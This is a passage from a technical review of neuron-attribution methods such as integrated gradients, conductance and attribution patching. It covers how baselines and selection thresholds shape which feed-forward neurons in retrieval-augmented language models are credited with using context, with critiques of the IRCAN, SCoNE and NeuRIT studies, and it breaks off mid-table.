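If the studies did use the last position, "context-aware" has a narrower meaning. A feed-forward neuron at that position could help turn the evidence that attention has collected into an answer. But a neuron that picks out a date or a name at the passage's own tokens would get no score for doing so, even if the answer depended on it. Both Shi and colleagues and Kim and Park later amplify a neuron's weights, however, which changes what it does at every position, including those inside the passages.

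### Moving the input instead

In IRCAN's procedure the prompt stays fixed and the researcher sets the neurons by hand. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, moved the input from a baseline to its actual value instead, and let the neurons follow. They called the resulting score conductance. For a neuron with activation y it is

∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα,

where dy/dα is how fast the activation changes as the input moves.

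Dhamdhere and colleagues originally wrote this as a sum over all the parts of the input, which was slow and needed special gradient operations. Shrikumar and colleagues used the chain rule to reduce the sum to the single product above, which needs only ordinary gradients, and called the method Neuron Integrated Gradients. In practice, one moves the input in small steps, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, and adds up the results. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies the method to a cross-encoder, a model that takes a query and a passage together and estimates how relevant the passage is.

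The software library Captum has a function called NeuronIntegratedGradients which, despite its name, does not score neurons by their effect on the model's answer. According to Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, it treats a neuron's activation as the output and scores the inputs by their contribution to it.

Conductance depends on when each neuron responds as the input moves along the path. Suppose, in the worked example, a rises steadily along the whole path, while b rises four times as fast and reaches 1 after a quarter of it. Both neurons start and end at the same values as before, and the total is still 0.881, but b now gets 0.701 and a only 0.179. b gets more because most of the rise in P happens during the first quarter of the path, when b is rising faster than a.

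An advantage of this approach is that the neurons only take combinations of values that the model produces for some input. When researchers set a layer by hand, they may create combinations that never occur. However, the inputs between the baseline and the real input are still artificial. For text, Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a baseline in which all word vectors are zero, and a word vector scaled halfway to zero does not correspond to any word.

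The conductances of a hidden layer's neurons add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole difference between the two outputs, only if every effect of the input passes through those neurons. In a transformer, part of the signal bypasses each feed-forward layer, so the neurons of one layer account for only part of the difference.

A prompt without retrieved passages is shorter than one with them, so integrated gradients cannot follow a straight line from one to the other. Researchers would have to keep the prompt at full length and gradually scale up the vectors of the passages' tokens. None of the three central studies did this.

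### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates what activation patching, which gives a neuron its value from another prompt, would do to the output. It covers all neurons at once by assuming that the output keeps changing at the rate it has at the starting point. To estimate the effect of resetting a neuron to its question-only value, a researcher computes

(v_cq − v_q) × ∂P/∂v at v_cq.

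This is IRCAN's formula with one step instead of 20. It needs one forward pass on the question alone, and one forward and backward pass on the prompt with context, which gives the gradients for every neuron in every layer. With one step, moving the neurons separately or together gives the same scores, because both paths end at the actual activations and the method uses only the gradient there.

Saturation can make the estimate far too low. In the worked example, the gradient with both neurons at 1 is about 0.0003, so attribution patching gives a score of 0.0003. Resetting a actually lowers P by 0.018, about 66 times as much. The estimate can also be too high. If the researcher starts from the question-only run and estimates the effect of adding the context's activations, the gradient is 0.63 for each neuron. The two scores add up to 1.26, although a probability cannot change by more than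 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the same calculation under the name "gradient × difference-from-reference". It did about as well as Neuron Integrated Gradients on their small image model, but they advise against it in most cases because of saturation. Using a logit or a logit difference as the target avoids saturation from the final conversion to probabilities, but saturation can still occur earlier in the network.

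### How many steps, and at what cost

The sum over a fixed number of steps only approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because its output changed in a less regular way. Shi and colleagues use 20 steps, following the BERT study, and report that this number worked well. Lee and colleagues also use 20, as do Kim and Park.

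In the worked example, the 20-step sum gives each neuron a score of 0.423 on the joint path instead of 0.440, about 4% too low. This is because the sum includes the gradient at the end of the path, which is almost zero, but leaves out the gradient at the start, which is 0.63. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives 0.441 with the same amount of computation. When only a moves, the 20-step sum gives 0.0154 instead of 0.0179, which is 14% too low, while two forward passes would give the exact value.

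The error differs between neurons because it depends on how the gradient varies along each neuron's path. Neurons with similar scores can therefore swap places in the ranking, which matters near the cutoff of a top-20 list. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in output and using more steps if they do not. For a layer of neurons, this means comparing the sum of the scores with the change in P when the researcher resets the whole layer, which takes only two forward passes.

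The methods require very different amounts of computation. The table gives the number of computations for one question in Llama-3-8B, excluding the run on the question alone. A gradient computation is a forward pass followed by a backward pass.

| Method | What moves | Score of a in the worked example | Computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting each neuron | one neuron | 0.018 | 458,753 forward passes |
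| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | one neuron | 0.015 | 9,175,040 gradients |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | one layer | 0.423 | 640 gradients |
| Conductance, 20 steps | the input | depends on how a and b follow the input | 20 gradients |
| Attribution patching | nothing | 0.0003 | 1 gradient |

Integrated gradients is feasible for models with millions of neurons if all the neurons in a layer change together along one path, because each backward pass then gives the gradients of all of them. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* describes the method as requiring too much computation for models of this size, which is true if each neuron has its own path. Researchers could change the neurons in all 32 layers at once, with only 20 gradient computations in total. But setting the later layers' activations directly would stop earlier neurons from influencing the answer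 through those layers, so the scores would leave out part of the earlier neurons' effect.

IRCAN took less than 2 hours to score the neurons of a 2-billion-parameter model on COSE_KRE, and at most 18 hours for the 13-billion-parameter one. Shi and colleagues note that the time also depends on the number and length of the examples. The COSE_KRE contexts are short explanations, so prompts with five or ten retrieved passages would take longer per question. Researchers score the neurons once, before they edit the model, so scoring adds no time when the edited model answers questions.

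## Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline determines what an attribution score measures. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates an integrated-gradients score into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients, and the choice of baseline affects both.

The choice of baseline can greatly change a neuron's distance from it, as the activations that Kim and Park report for their five selected neurons show. They averaged each neuron's activation at the last position of the prompt over 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The neuron with the clearest decline averaged 6.85 with gold passages and 5.89 with distractors, so its gold activation is 6.85 from a baseline of zero but only 0.96 from a distractor baseline. Neuron 8140 in layer 27 averaged −3.37 with gold passages and −3.51 with distractors, which puts its gold activation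 3.37 below zero but 0.14 above the distractor baseline. If the average gradient were the same along the paths from both baselines, this neuron's score would change sign with the baseline. Across the five neurons, swapping gold passages for distractors moved the average activation by only 4% to 25% of its distance from zero.

### Six baselines

| Baseline | Question the score answers | Main weakness |
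|---|---|---|
| Zero activation (knowledge neurons) | What does the neuron contribute by being active at all? | Includes neurons that do the same thing on every prompt |
| Question alone (IRCAN, NeuRIT, SCoNE) | What changes when the context is added? | Length, format and instructions may change too |
| Average activation over many prompts | What is unusual about this prompt? | The neuron may never take its average value |
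| Padded input | What does the text add to a prompt of the same length? | The model may not treat padding as missing text |
| Neutral text of equal length | What does this passage add beyond any other text? | Neutral text is easy to dismiss, unlike a distractor |
| Same prompt with a distractor in place of the relevant passage | What changes because the passage supports the answer? | The passages also differ in wording and content |

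Only the last baseline measures relevance against distraction directly.

A baseline of zero has a clear meaning in a feed-forward layer, because a neuron at zero adds nothing to the layer's output. But some neurons are rarely near zero. Neuron 8140, for example, stays at about −3.4 whether the passage is relevant or distracting, so a zero baseline could give it a large score even though its activation barely changes.

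An average activation can be just as unrealistic a baseline. If a neuron is at 0 on half of the prompts and at 6 on the other half, its average is 3, which never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about climate and weather data, where the system may never reach the mean state. It also points out that having to choose a baseline is useful because it makes the question being asked explicit.

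The question-only baseline of the three central studies combines two effects. Let v_question, v_distractor and v_gold be a neuron's activation on the question alone, with a distractor and with a gold passage. Then

v_gold − v_question = (v_distractor − v_question) + (v_gold − v_distractor).

The first bracket is the neuron's response to having any passage in the prompt, even an unhelpful one, and the second is its response to that passage being the right one. Suppose one neuron's activation is 0.5 on the question alone, 2.8 with a distractor and 3 with the gold passage, while another's is 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If the average gradient is 0.04 throughout, their scores with the question-only baseline are 0.1 and 0.04, so the first neuron ranks higher. With the distractor as baseline, their scores are 0.008 and 0.04, so the second neuron ranks higher.

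Lee and colleagues pair each question with a relevant and an irrelevant passage, and use the question alone as the baseline for both. A neuron's response to getting any passage therefore enters both scores, which may be part of the reason why the two conditions produced largely the same candidate neurons. They could compare the conditions more directly by using the irrelevant passage as the baseline for the relevant one, after matching the lengths.

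Swapping in a distractor has its own weakness, because a neuron can get a positive score even if it ignores the question. Suppose the question is about Timothy Shay Arthur's magazine, with the 1844 passage as gold and the 2002 passage as the distractor. A neuron that responds to the 1844 passage and makes "1844" more likely gets a positive score. It also gets one when the question is about Jay Babcock's magazine and the passages switch roles. Its activation is then lower on the actual prompt than on the baseline, but it also makes the new target less likely, and the product of the two negative values is positive.

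A stricter baseline keeps both passages in the prompt and swaps the question. The actual prompt asks about Arthur's magazine and the baseline prompt asks about Babcock's. A neuron that responds only to the 1844 passage then has about the same activation in both prompts, so it scores close to zero. The remaining scores measure how the question affects the model's use of the passages.

### Testing whether a baseline is neutral

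A baseline that looks empty to a researcher can still produce a confident output. Vast and colleagues faced this problem in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, which scores the neurons of MonoBERT, a model that classifies a passage as relevant or non-relevant to a query. They wanted a baseline that makes the two labels equally probable. A black picture is the obvious choice for images, but they found no obvious equivalent for a query and a passage.

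They therefore tried four candidates on 1,000 inputs from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries and passages. They replaced either all the tokens or only the query's tokens, using either padding tokens or vectors of zeros. For each version, they subtracted the probability of "non-relevant" from that of "relevant" and averaged the results:

| Input | Average gap between the labels |
|---|---|
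| Original | 1 |
| All tokens padded | 0.21 |
| All tokens set to zero vectors | 0.67 |
| Only the query padded | 1 |
| Only the query set to zero vectors | 1 |

They chose full padding because its average gap, 0.21, was the closest to zero. This baseline still isn't neutral, since that gap means an average probability of about 0.6 for "relevant" and 0.4 for "non-relevant". Scores measured from it account for the gap's growth from 0.21 to 1, but not for the first 0.21. An average can also hide differences between inputs, since gaps of 1 and −1 would average to zero.

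The last two rows are the most surprising because the classifier still labelled the passage relevant, with very high confidence, after the query was removed. Vast and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps MonoBERT scores some passages as relevant whatever the query. A researcher who assumed that removing the query also removed the relevance signal would have been wrong. These results come from one BERT-based classifier, so they are weak evidence of how Llama would treat padding.

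*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) uses a different standard. It compares baselines made of zeros, mask tokens, padding and the average embedding in the language model RoBERTa, and recommends a baseline whose output is as close to zero as possible, so that the scores add up to the output itself. A distractor baseline meets neither standard, because the model may give the wrong answer a high probability there. This is deliberate, since a study of distraction needs scores that describe the move from the wrong answer to the right one.

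### What else changes with the context

Taking the passages out of a prompt makes it much shorter, and length alone can affect a neuron. An attention head's weights across positions add up to 1, so hundreds of extra tokens can leave less weight for the question, whatever those tokens are about. The extra tokens also move the question further from the start of the prompt.

SCoNE's two prompts differ in format as well as system instructions. The longer prompt has a "Background" heading and numbered, titled documents, while the shorter one has only the question. Filling the longer prompt's ten document slots with neutral passages would give a baseline with the same instruction and headings and roughly the same length. Using the longer instruction in both prompts without adding passages would not be enough, because the model's output may then mention the missing documents.

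IRCAN's baseline differs between its datasets. In the multiple-choice data, the baseline keeps the question and its options. In MemoTrap, the "context" is the instruction, so the baseline contains only the opening of the proverb. The MemoTrap score therefore mixes the effect of the instruction to write a quote with the effect of the specified ending. A better baseline would use the same instruction with the proverb's usual ending, which changes one word and keeps the task the same.

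Small changes in format can affect which neurons rank highly. When Shi and colleagues repeated their search on COSE_KRE with a different ending to the prompt, such as "Answer:" instead of "The correct answer is", over 50% of the top 300 neurons stayed the same. They see this as a sign of robustness, and the overlap is far greater than chance would give. Still, a few words unrelated to the context may have replaced up to half of the list. They changed the wording in both the prompts with context and those without. A difference in wording between the two could matter more, because it would directly affect the distance from the baseline.

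NeuRIT's baseline may not include the question. Lee and colleagues define the baseline as the activation on the query alone, but their printed examples divide each prompt into two fields. Field C contains the passage, the question and the proposed answer, while field q contains only the instruction to reply YES or NO and the words "The correct answer is". If their code computes the baseline from field q alone, the score measures the combined effect of adding the question, the proposed answer and the passage. The question and the proposed answer are identical in the relevant and irrelevant conditions, so neurons that respond to them could score highly in both and add to the overlap. This problem does not arise if the code puts the question back into the baseline prompt. Anyone who reuses the method should check which prompt the code uses before interpreting the scores.

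### States that the model never enters

Integrated gradients moves a layer's neurons from their question-only values to their full-prompt values while the rest of the model processes the full prompt. Only the end of this path is a state that the model reaches in normal operation. At the start, the layer's activations come from a prompt without the passages that the rest of the model is processing.

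The points between the baseline and the input can produce scores for effects that never occur on either prompt. Suppose adding the passages lowers neuron a's activation from 2 to 0 and raises neuron b's from 0 to 2, and the output is the product of the two activations. The output is then 0 on both prompts, but 1 halfway along the path, where both activations are 1. Integrated gradients assigns −2 to a and 2 to b. These scores add up to zero, as they should, but b could still rank near the top of a list even though the passages don't change the output. Moving one neuron at a time doesn't solve this. Resetting a to 2 while b stays at 2 raises the output to 4, so a scores −4, again because of a combination that neither prompt produces.

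Researchers have long known of such problems with input baselines. According to *FRInGe* (2026), Sturmfels and colleagues argued in 2020 that each baseline defines missing information differently. This was a reason to average over many baselines instead of relying on one. The expected gradients method averages over baselines drawn from real data. Discretized integrated gradients replaces each step along the path with real token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

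Neither method fully solves the problem. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which is about genetic data, points out that the points between two real endpoints can still be unreal. Even if every coordinate has a valid value, nobody may have observed the combination. Both problems apply to neurons. Neurons also have no equivalent of a vocabulary, so there is no list of valid values to choose from.

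An all-zero baseline can considerably distort attributions in language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) examined the gradients along a path from all-zero embeddings to a real prompt. Near the start of the path, the gradients concentrated on the first few tokens. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, which are early positions that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. These gradients were large enough to dominate the total, and in one example they obscured the most important word, "Columbia". Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

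The same study tested several methods by removing the tokens that each ranked highest and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. It used six open models and two tasks, with 20 steps for integrated gradients. The simplest comparison is with a method that multiplies each input by its gradient at the real prompt, without using a path. Integrated gradients did clearly worse than this method in six of the twelve combinations of model and task, about equally well in five and better in one. The largest gap was in Gemma-3 1B on one task, where removing the tokens chosen by integrated gradients lowered the log-probability by 0.69, compared with 1.56 for the simpler method. The study concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models, which is too sweeping given that it matched or beat the simpler method in half the combinations.

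This result doesn't carry over directly to neurons. IRCAN and its successors leave the prompt intact, so they never feed the model an almost empty input, and their baseline activations come from a real prompt. But they use the same number of steps, and none of the three papers reports how the gradients vary along the path. Researchers could check this with the gradients they already compute. If most of a neuron's score comes from the first few steps, the score may be due to the artificial state at the start of the path.

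A model's output can also change unexpectedly along a path between two real texts. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) blended the embeddings of pairs of sentences in six open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In about 20% of cases, the probability of an output differed by more than 0.05 from a simple interpolation between its values for the two sentences.

Some models have a natural baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a model that learned to fill in masked tokens at every position, so the mask token represents missing information. Llama and Mistral are autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token rather than fill in masked ones, and zero vectors and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. *AxBench* (2025) instead uses the embedding of a single space, which is real text. However, it applies the method to intermediate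 representations, and a vector from the input layer may be unusual in a later layer.

For retrieved passages, the safest remedy is a baseline prompt as similar as possible to the actual one. If the prompts differ only in one passage or only in the question, most neurons' activations should change less along the path from the baseline to the actual prompt, so the layer should stay closer to states that really occur in the model.

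### Using more than one baseline

Researchers can average the scores over several distractors for the same question, so that the result depends less on the wording of any one of them. With ten distractors, however, scoring Llama-3-8B layer by layer would take 6,400 gradient computations per question instead of 640. *XU-RS* (2026), which scores the tokens of a prompt instead of neurons, used 128 reference inputs, with 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

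The baselines have to come from different prompts, because choosing several points on the line between one baseline and the actual value adds no new comparison. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that averaging over baselines along this line is the same as weighting the gradients on it differently. If the baselines are spread evenly, the weight rises steadily from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the actual value. IRCAN's formula would apply the same weights if one took its notation literally. This weighting may help reduce the influence of unrealistic states near the original baseline, but the scores no longer add up to the full change in output. And if the original baseline lacks the question or has a different instruction, every point on the line contains part of that mismatch.

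### A procedure

1. State the question as a comparison between two prompts. "Which neurons respond to retrieved text?" calls for a prompt with passages and one without. "Which neurons help the model use the relevant passage instead of a distractor?" calls for two prompts that both contain passages.

2. Match the prompts. Print both in full, as the model receives them, and compare the instructions, headings, number and order of passages, length in tokens and final words. Any remaining difference could be what the neurons are responding to.

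3. Confirm that the baseline removes the behaviour. Run the model on the baseline prompt and check, for each question separately, that it no longer prefers the right answer. It may know the answer already. In the experiments by Kim and Park, the unedited Llama-3-8B answered about 15% of HotpotQA questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Then keep the actual prompt, reset a whole layer to its baseline activations and measure the target output again. If it hardly changes, either the layer has little effect on this comparison or its neurons' effects cancel out, and high scores there need extra caution.

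4. Repeat the scoring with a second baseline from a different prompt, and compare the rankings. A neuron that ranks highly against the question alone but scores near zero against a distractor probably responds to retrieved text in general. One that scores highly only against the distractor may have been too far down the first ranking to be selected. Neurons that rank highly under both are the best candidates for ablation, though a neuron that merely repeats the content of the gold passage could be among them. Swapping the question while keeping both passages would help to rule that out.

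## From scores to sets of neurons: thresholds, counting and overlap

Each attribution score describes one neuron on one question, so scoring Llama-3-8B's neurons on 100 questions produces almost 46 million scores. Researchers have to reduce these to a set of neurons small enough to edit or retrain. All three central studies make a short list of neurons for each question and then count how often each neuron appears on the lists.

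| Method | Questions | List for each question | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCAN | varies by dataset | 20 highest scores, after a 10% cut | the 1 to 16 most frequent neurons |
| SCoNE | 100 | neurons in both the top 50 by score and the top 50 by variability | the 5 most frequent neurons |
| NeuRIT | 389, each with a relevant and an irrelevant passage | 20 highest scores for each passage, after a 10% cut | 100 relevant, 100 irrelevant and 30 shared neurons |

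### Counting recurrences

Shi and colleagues drop the neurons below a 10% threshold and then take the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each question. They don't specify what the 10% refers to. If it means the top tenth of all neurons, it has no effect, because the top 20 are always among the top 45,875. If it means 10% of the highest score, it can shorten the list. For example, if the highest score for a question is 0.5 and only eight neurons score above 0.05, the list would have eight neurons instead of 20.

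Unlike averaging the scores, counting prevents a few questions with very large scores from dominating the result. But it discards a lot of information. With a top-20 cutoff, a neuron that ranks first on 50 questions gets the same count as one that ranks 20th on 50 questions, and a neuron that ranks 21st on every question gets a count of zero.

Shi and colleagues choose how many neurons to keep by trying every number from 1 to 16, combined with different strengths of amplification, on a random half of each dataset. They report accuracy on the other half. This is a sound way to tune an edit, but it sets the cutoff by how well the edit works rather than by a gap in the scores or counts. The neuron just below the cutoff may therefore respond to context as much as the one just above it.

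### Variability in SCoNE

To exclude neurons that respond to any retrieved text, Kim and Park put the questions in a fixed order and compare each score with the neuron's average over the previous three questions. If A_t is the neuron's attribution score on question t, its variability is

V_t = |A_t − (A_{t−1} + A_{t−2} + A_{t−3})/3|.

For each question, Kim and Park consider only neurons with a positive attribution score, and select those that are among both the 50 with the highest scores and the 50 with the highest variability. They then keep the five neurons selected on the most questions. A neuron that scores 0.10 on every question has a variability of zero, so it is excluded. A neuron that scores 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03 on three questions and 0.13 on the next has a variability of 0.10 on that fourth question, and is probably selected for it.

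The variation between questions is weak evidence about relevance, because every mining prompt has the same mix of two gold passages and eight distractors. The prompts differ in subject, answer and wording, and in how confident the model is. A neuron that makes any date more probable would score highly when the answer is a date and near zero otherwise. It could pass the variability test even if it raised the probability of the dates in the distractors as much as that of the date in the gold passage.

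The measure also favours neurons with large scores, because it uses the absolute deviation. A neuron whose scores alternate between 0.20 and 0.30 varies more by this measure than one whose scores alternate between 0 and 0.04, although the second neuron's scores vary far more relative to their average. Dividing by the average score would correct this, but would give very large values to neurons whose average is close to zero.

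The window of three questions has no obvious justification either. Suppose a neuron's scores on different questions are independent and have variance σ². The average of three earlier scores then has variance σ²/3, so the average of V² is σ² + σ²/3 = 4σ²/3. Over many questions, the windowed measure should therefore rank neurons much as ordinary variance does, unless neighbouring questions are related. The main difference is that the windowed measure gives each neuron a separate value for each question. This value tends to be high when the attribution score is high, which makes it easier for a neuron to get onto both lists at once.

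### How much NeuRIT's candidates overlap

*Neuro-RIT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the NeuRIT paper, reported 7,380 candidate neurons for relevant passages and 7,036 for irrelevant ones, with 6,240 neurons in both sets. Together, the sets contain 7,380 + 7,036 − 6,240 = 8,176 different neurons. Their Jaccard index, the number of shared neurons divided by this total, is therefore 0.76. The index is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets.

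Two random sets of these sizes would share about 113 neurons (7,380 × 7,036 / 458,752 ≈ 113). The actual overlap is 55 times as large. But random sets are too weak a comparison, because many neurons have almost no effect on the choice between YES and NO, so they could not become candidates under either condition.

A stricter comparison assumes that only a limited pool of neurons can become candidates. If the two sets were independent random draws from a pool of about 8,300 neurons, the expected overlap would be 6,240, leaving 1,140 neurons found only with relevant passages and 796 found only with irrelevant ones. The researchers found exactly these numbers. The counts alone therefore give no evidence that any of the neurons is specific to one kind of passage. The match doesn't prove that the differences are random, because the pool size was picked to fit the overlap.

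Researchers could test this by mining the relevant condition twice, with a different supporting passage for each question the second time. If the two relevant sets also had a Jaccard index of about 0.76, the relevant and irrelevant sets would differ no more than two runs of the same condition. Shi and colleagues' test with a different prompt ending, on another dataset, provides a rough comparison. Their top 300 overlapped by more than half, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of at least 0.33. Unless the overlap was about 86% or more, changing a few words at the end of their prompts altered their list more than swapping a relevant passage for an irrelevant one altered NeuRIT's. This is only a hint, though, because the lists have very different lengths.

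Lee and colleagues see the overlap as natural because neurons in language models often take part in several functions. They remove the 6,240 shared neurons from both sets, which leaves 1,140 relevant and 796 irrelevant candidates. They then cut each set to 100 neurons and keep the 30 most frequent shared neurons as a third group. Shared neurons make up 76% of all candidates but only 13% of the final 230, so a chart of the final groups makes the two conditions look much more separate than they do in the scores.

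### The threshold of 130

It is unclear how Lee and colleagues narrowed 1,140 and 796 candidates to 100 each. They describe k = 130 as an occurrence threshold that yields 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant neurons. Read literally, this means each of the 100 neurons appears on at least 130 of the 389 lists for its condition. That would require at least 13,000 entries, but 389 lists of 20 neurons contain only 7,780.

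The number of candidates lowers the limit much further. If the lists contain 7,380 different neurons, at most 400 of the 7,780 places can be repeats. A neuron that appears 130 times uses 129 of these, so at most three relevant neurons could reach the threshold. The same calculation allows five for irrelevant passages.

There are at least three ways to explain the number:

- It could be a number of neurons instead of a number of appearances, since 100 + 30 = 130. Lee and colleagues may have taken the 130 most frequent neurons for each kind of passage and found that 30 were on both lists.
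- It could be the total number kept for each kind of passage, made up of 100 specific neurons and 30 shared ones that the researchers selected separately. This fits the appendix of the current version, which describes removing the shared candidates before choosing the most frequent of the rest.
- It could be a real occurrence threshold if they counted appearances before cutting each list to 20 neurons. The longer lists would have room for 100 neurons to appear 130 times. It would be quite a coincidence, though, for the same threshold to select exactly 100 neurons from both groups.

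The explanations lead to different sets of neurons. If the researchers took the top 130 from each ranking and then removed the overlap, a "relevant" neuron could rank 131st for irrelevant passages and respond almost equally to both kinds of passage. If they removed all 6,240 shared candidates first, a relevant neuron could not be on any of the candidate lists for irrelevant passages. The paper does not make clear which procedure they used, so anyone repeating the work should save the count for every neuron and report the cutoff as either a count or a rank.

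If the candidates did come from lists of 20, at least 6,980 of the 7,380 relevant candidates would have appeared for only one question. Even if the final 100 relevant neurons accounted for all 400 repeats, they would have appeared for only five of the 389 questions on average. That is more often than chance, because random lists would produce only about 65 repeats in total. But it is weak support for treating these neurons as a general mechanism for processing relevant passages, which is a more serious problem than the wording. The 6,240 shared neurons would mostly be ones that matter for a particular question, whichever passage comes with it.

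### Subtracting lists or comparing scores

Set subtraction doesn't account for how far a neuron's score is from the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff for getting onto a list is 0.010. Neuron X scores 0.050 with the relevant passage and 0.011 with the irrelevant one, while neuron Y scores 0.0101 and 0.0099. Subtraction removes X because it is on both lists, and keeps Y as specific to relevant passages. Yet X's score changes by 0.039, almost 200 times as much as Y's, which changes by 0.0002.

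Many neurons near the bottom of a list have similar scores, so a small change in the wording or in the number of integration steps can push one of them over the cutoff in one condition and not the other. Neurons with very high scores in both conditions are on both lists, so subtraction removes them. The remaining neurons therefore include an unusually large share of borderline cases. Counting over many questions should average out some of this noise, but it can do little if most candidates appear only once.

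A simple alternative is to subtract the scores before making any list. For N questions, a neuron's average difference is

D = (1/N) × Σ (A_relevant − A_irrelevant),

where both scores in each pair come from the same question. Neurons with the largest positive D contribute more to the target output with relevant passages, and those with the most negative D contribute more with irrelevant ones. X would now rank far above Y. Dividing D by its standard error would also lower the rank of neurons whose average depends on one or two questions.

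Subtracting one score from the other works only if both measure an effect on the same output. If NeuRIT's target was YES for relevant passages and NO for irrelevant ones, subtraction would double the error from a neuron that always favours YES instead of removing it. Researchers would first have to balance the labels.

A permutation test can show which differences are larger than chance would produce. For each question, the researcher randomly decides whether to swap the relevant and irrelevant scores, making the same decision for all neurons. The researcher then recomputes D for every neuron and records the largest value. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the top difference tends to be when the labels are random. A neuron passes if its real D is higher than the largest shuffled value in at least 95% of the repetitions.

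Using the largest value is important because testing each of the 458,752 neurons separately at the usual 5% level would let almost 23,000 pass by chance. The test needs only the saved scores and no further runs of the model. For NeuRIT's 389 questions and two conditions, the scores would take up about 1.4 gigabytes at four bytes per score.

Passing the permutation test would show that a neuron's scores differ between the two groups of passages, but not why they differ. If the irrelevant passages were as repetitive as NeuRIT's printed examples, a neuron could easily pass just because it responds to the subject of one article, so the passages would still need to be varied.

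### Removing common neurons

Some other studies exclude neurons because they recur. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, by Chen, Dejl and Toni, looks for neurons linked to particular facts. Like NeuRIT, it turns long answers into a choice between labels, here the letters of a multiple-choice question. It uses three differently worded prompts per question and shuffles the options.

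For each question, Chen, Dejl and Toni keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score. They then multiply each neuron's score by a weight that falls as the neuron appears for more questions:

weight = log(number of questions / (number of questions where the neuron appears + 1)).

Search engines use a similar formula to give less weight to words that occur in many documents. In the study's dataset of 552 questions on school subjects, a neuron that appears for one question gets about eight times the weight of one that appears for 275. The researchers take the 20 neurons with the highest weighted scores, then remove any that appear for more than 30% of the questions. This leaves an average of 12 to 17 neurons per question, depending on the subject or language.

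They examined some of the removed neurons by checking which tokens each neuron's value vector makes most probable. For one neuron these were "B" and words beginning with B, for another they were "in", "and" and "to", and for a third they were the names of months. These neurons can affect the answer, but only because they help to write a letter or a common word.

Removing the common neurons made the selection more specific to the question. The researchers doubled the activations of the selected neurons in Llama-2-7B and divided the change in the correct answer's probability on the related question by the change on unrelated ones. With the common neurons removed, this ratio rose from 2.8 to 4.4 for school subjects and from 10.4 to 41.2 for questions in six languages. When the researchers set the selected neurons to zero instead, the ratio rose from 1.8 to 5.6 for subjects and from 8.5 to 36.0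 for languages.

This rule wouldn't work unchanged for IRCAN and its successors. They are meant to find neurons that help the model use context on many different questions, and removing recurring neurons would remove these too. They could instead exclude neurons that recur on a control task with the same answer format but no retrieved passages. For NeuRIT, the control could be a set of simple YES/NO questions. A neuron that ranks highly on both tasks probably helps the model write the label, whatever the passage contains. Both tasks would need the same baseline, and it would have to work without passages, as zero activation does.

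*Edit Less, Achieve More*, which studies repeated updates to a model's stored facts, handles recurring neurons differently. It uses attribution to separate "knowledge-general" neurons, which are active across prompts, from "knowledge-specific" ones, and treats both as useful. NeuRIT also keeps and retrains some of its shared neurons, even though, according to the first version of its paper, they give no signal for distinguishing relevant from irrelevant context.

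### Negative scores

All three central studies select neurons with high positive scores. In SCoNE, this choice may exclude the neurons through which a distractor misleads the model.

Kim and Park exclude negative scores to avoid neurons that vary only between negative and near-zero values, whose contribution they call negligible. That is reasonable when the aim is to amplify helpful neurons. But a neuron whose score goes from −0.15 to 0 has a considerable effect on the answer, and would be an obvious candidate for a study of distraction. Researchers who want both helpful and harmful neurons should make two lists, one from each end of the ranking, because ranking by absolute value would mix the two kinds.

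Counting only the positive cases can also hide that a neuron helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose a neuron scores 0.1 on half of the questions and −0.1 on the other half. It may reach the top 20 on the first half and so get a high count, although its average score is zero and amplifying it could do as much harm as good.

SCoNE's variability measure favours this kind of neuron even more. If the neuron scores −0.1 on three questions in a row and then 0.1 on the fourth, its variability on the fourth is 0.2, twice its attribution score. The restriction to positive scores doesn't exclude the neuron, because the restriction applies only to the current question. Reporting each neuron's average score and its share of negative scores would show whether any selected neurons behave like this.

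### Stability across prompts and budgets

If a selection rule finds a real group of neurons, it should find mostly the same ones after small changes in the procedure. Shi and colleagues tested only one alternative prompt for each of two models, Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also edit at most 16 neurons, and we can't tell from the overlap of the top 300 how many of those 16 would stay the same. The very top of a ranking may be more stable than the rest, but they do not report whether it is.

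Lee and colleagues instead tested how the size of the set affects accuracy. Their usual groups of 100, 30 and 100 neurons gave an average accuracy of 68.46% over five datasets. Halving all three groups gave 68.15%, and doubling them gave 68.27%. Accuracy changed more on individual datasets. Either change lowered it by 1.3 to 1.4 points on HotpotQA and raised it by 0.6 to 0.9 points on Natural Questions.

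The small change in the average is weak evidence for the individual neurons. NeuRIT also fully retrains the three layers with the most irrelevant and shared neurons. Leaving out the separate neuron updates in that stage of training lowers the average by only 0.26 points. If all three budgets led to the same three layers, most of the training would have been the same.

### Which neurons make the difference in SCoNE

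Kim and Park tested their rule on more variations than the other studies did. They report the accuracy of the edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each, and several rows are the same:

| Selection | Natural Questions | SciQ | HotpotQA |
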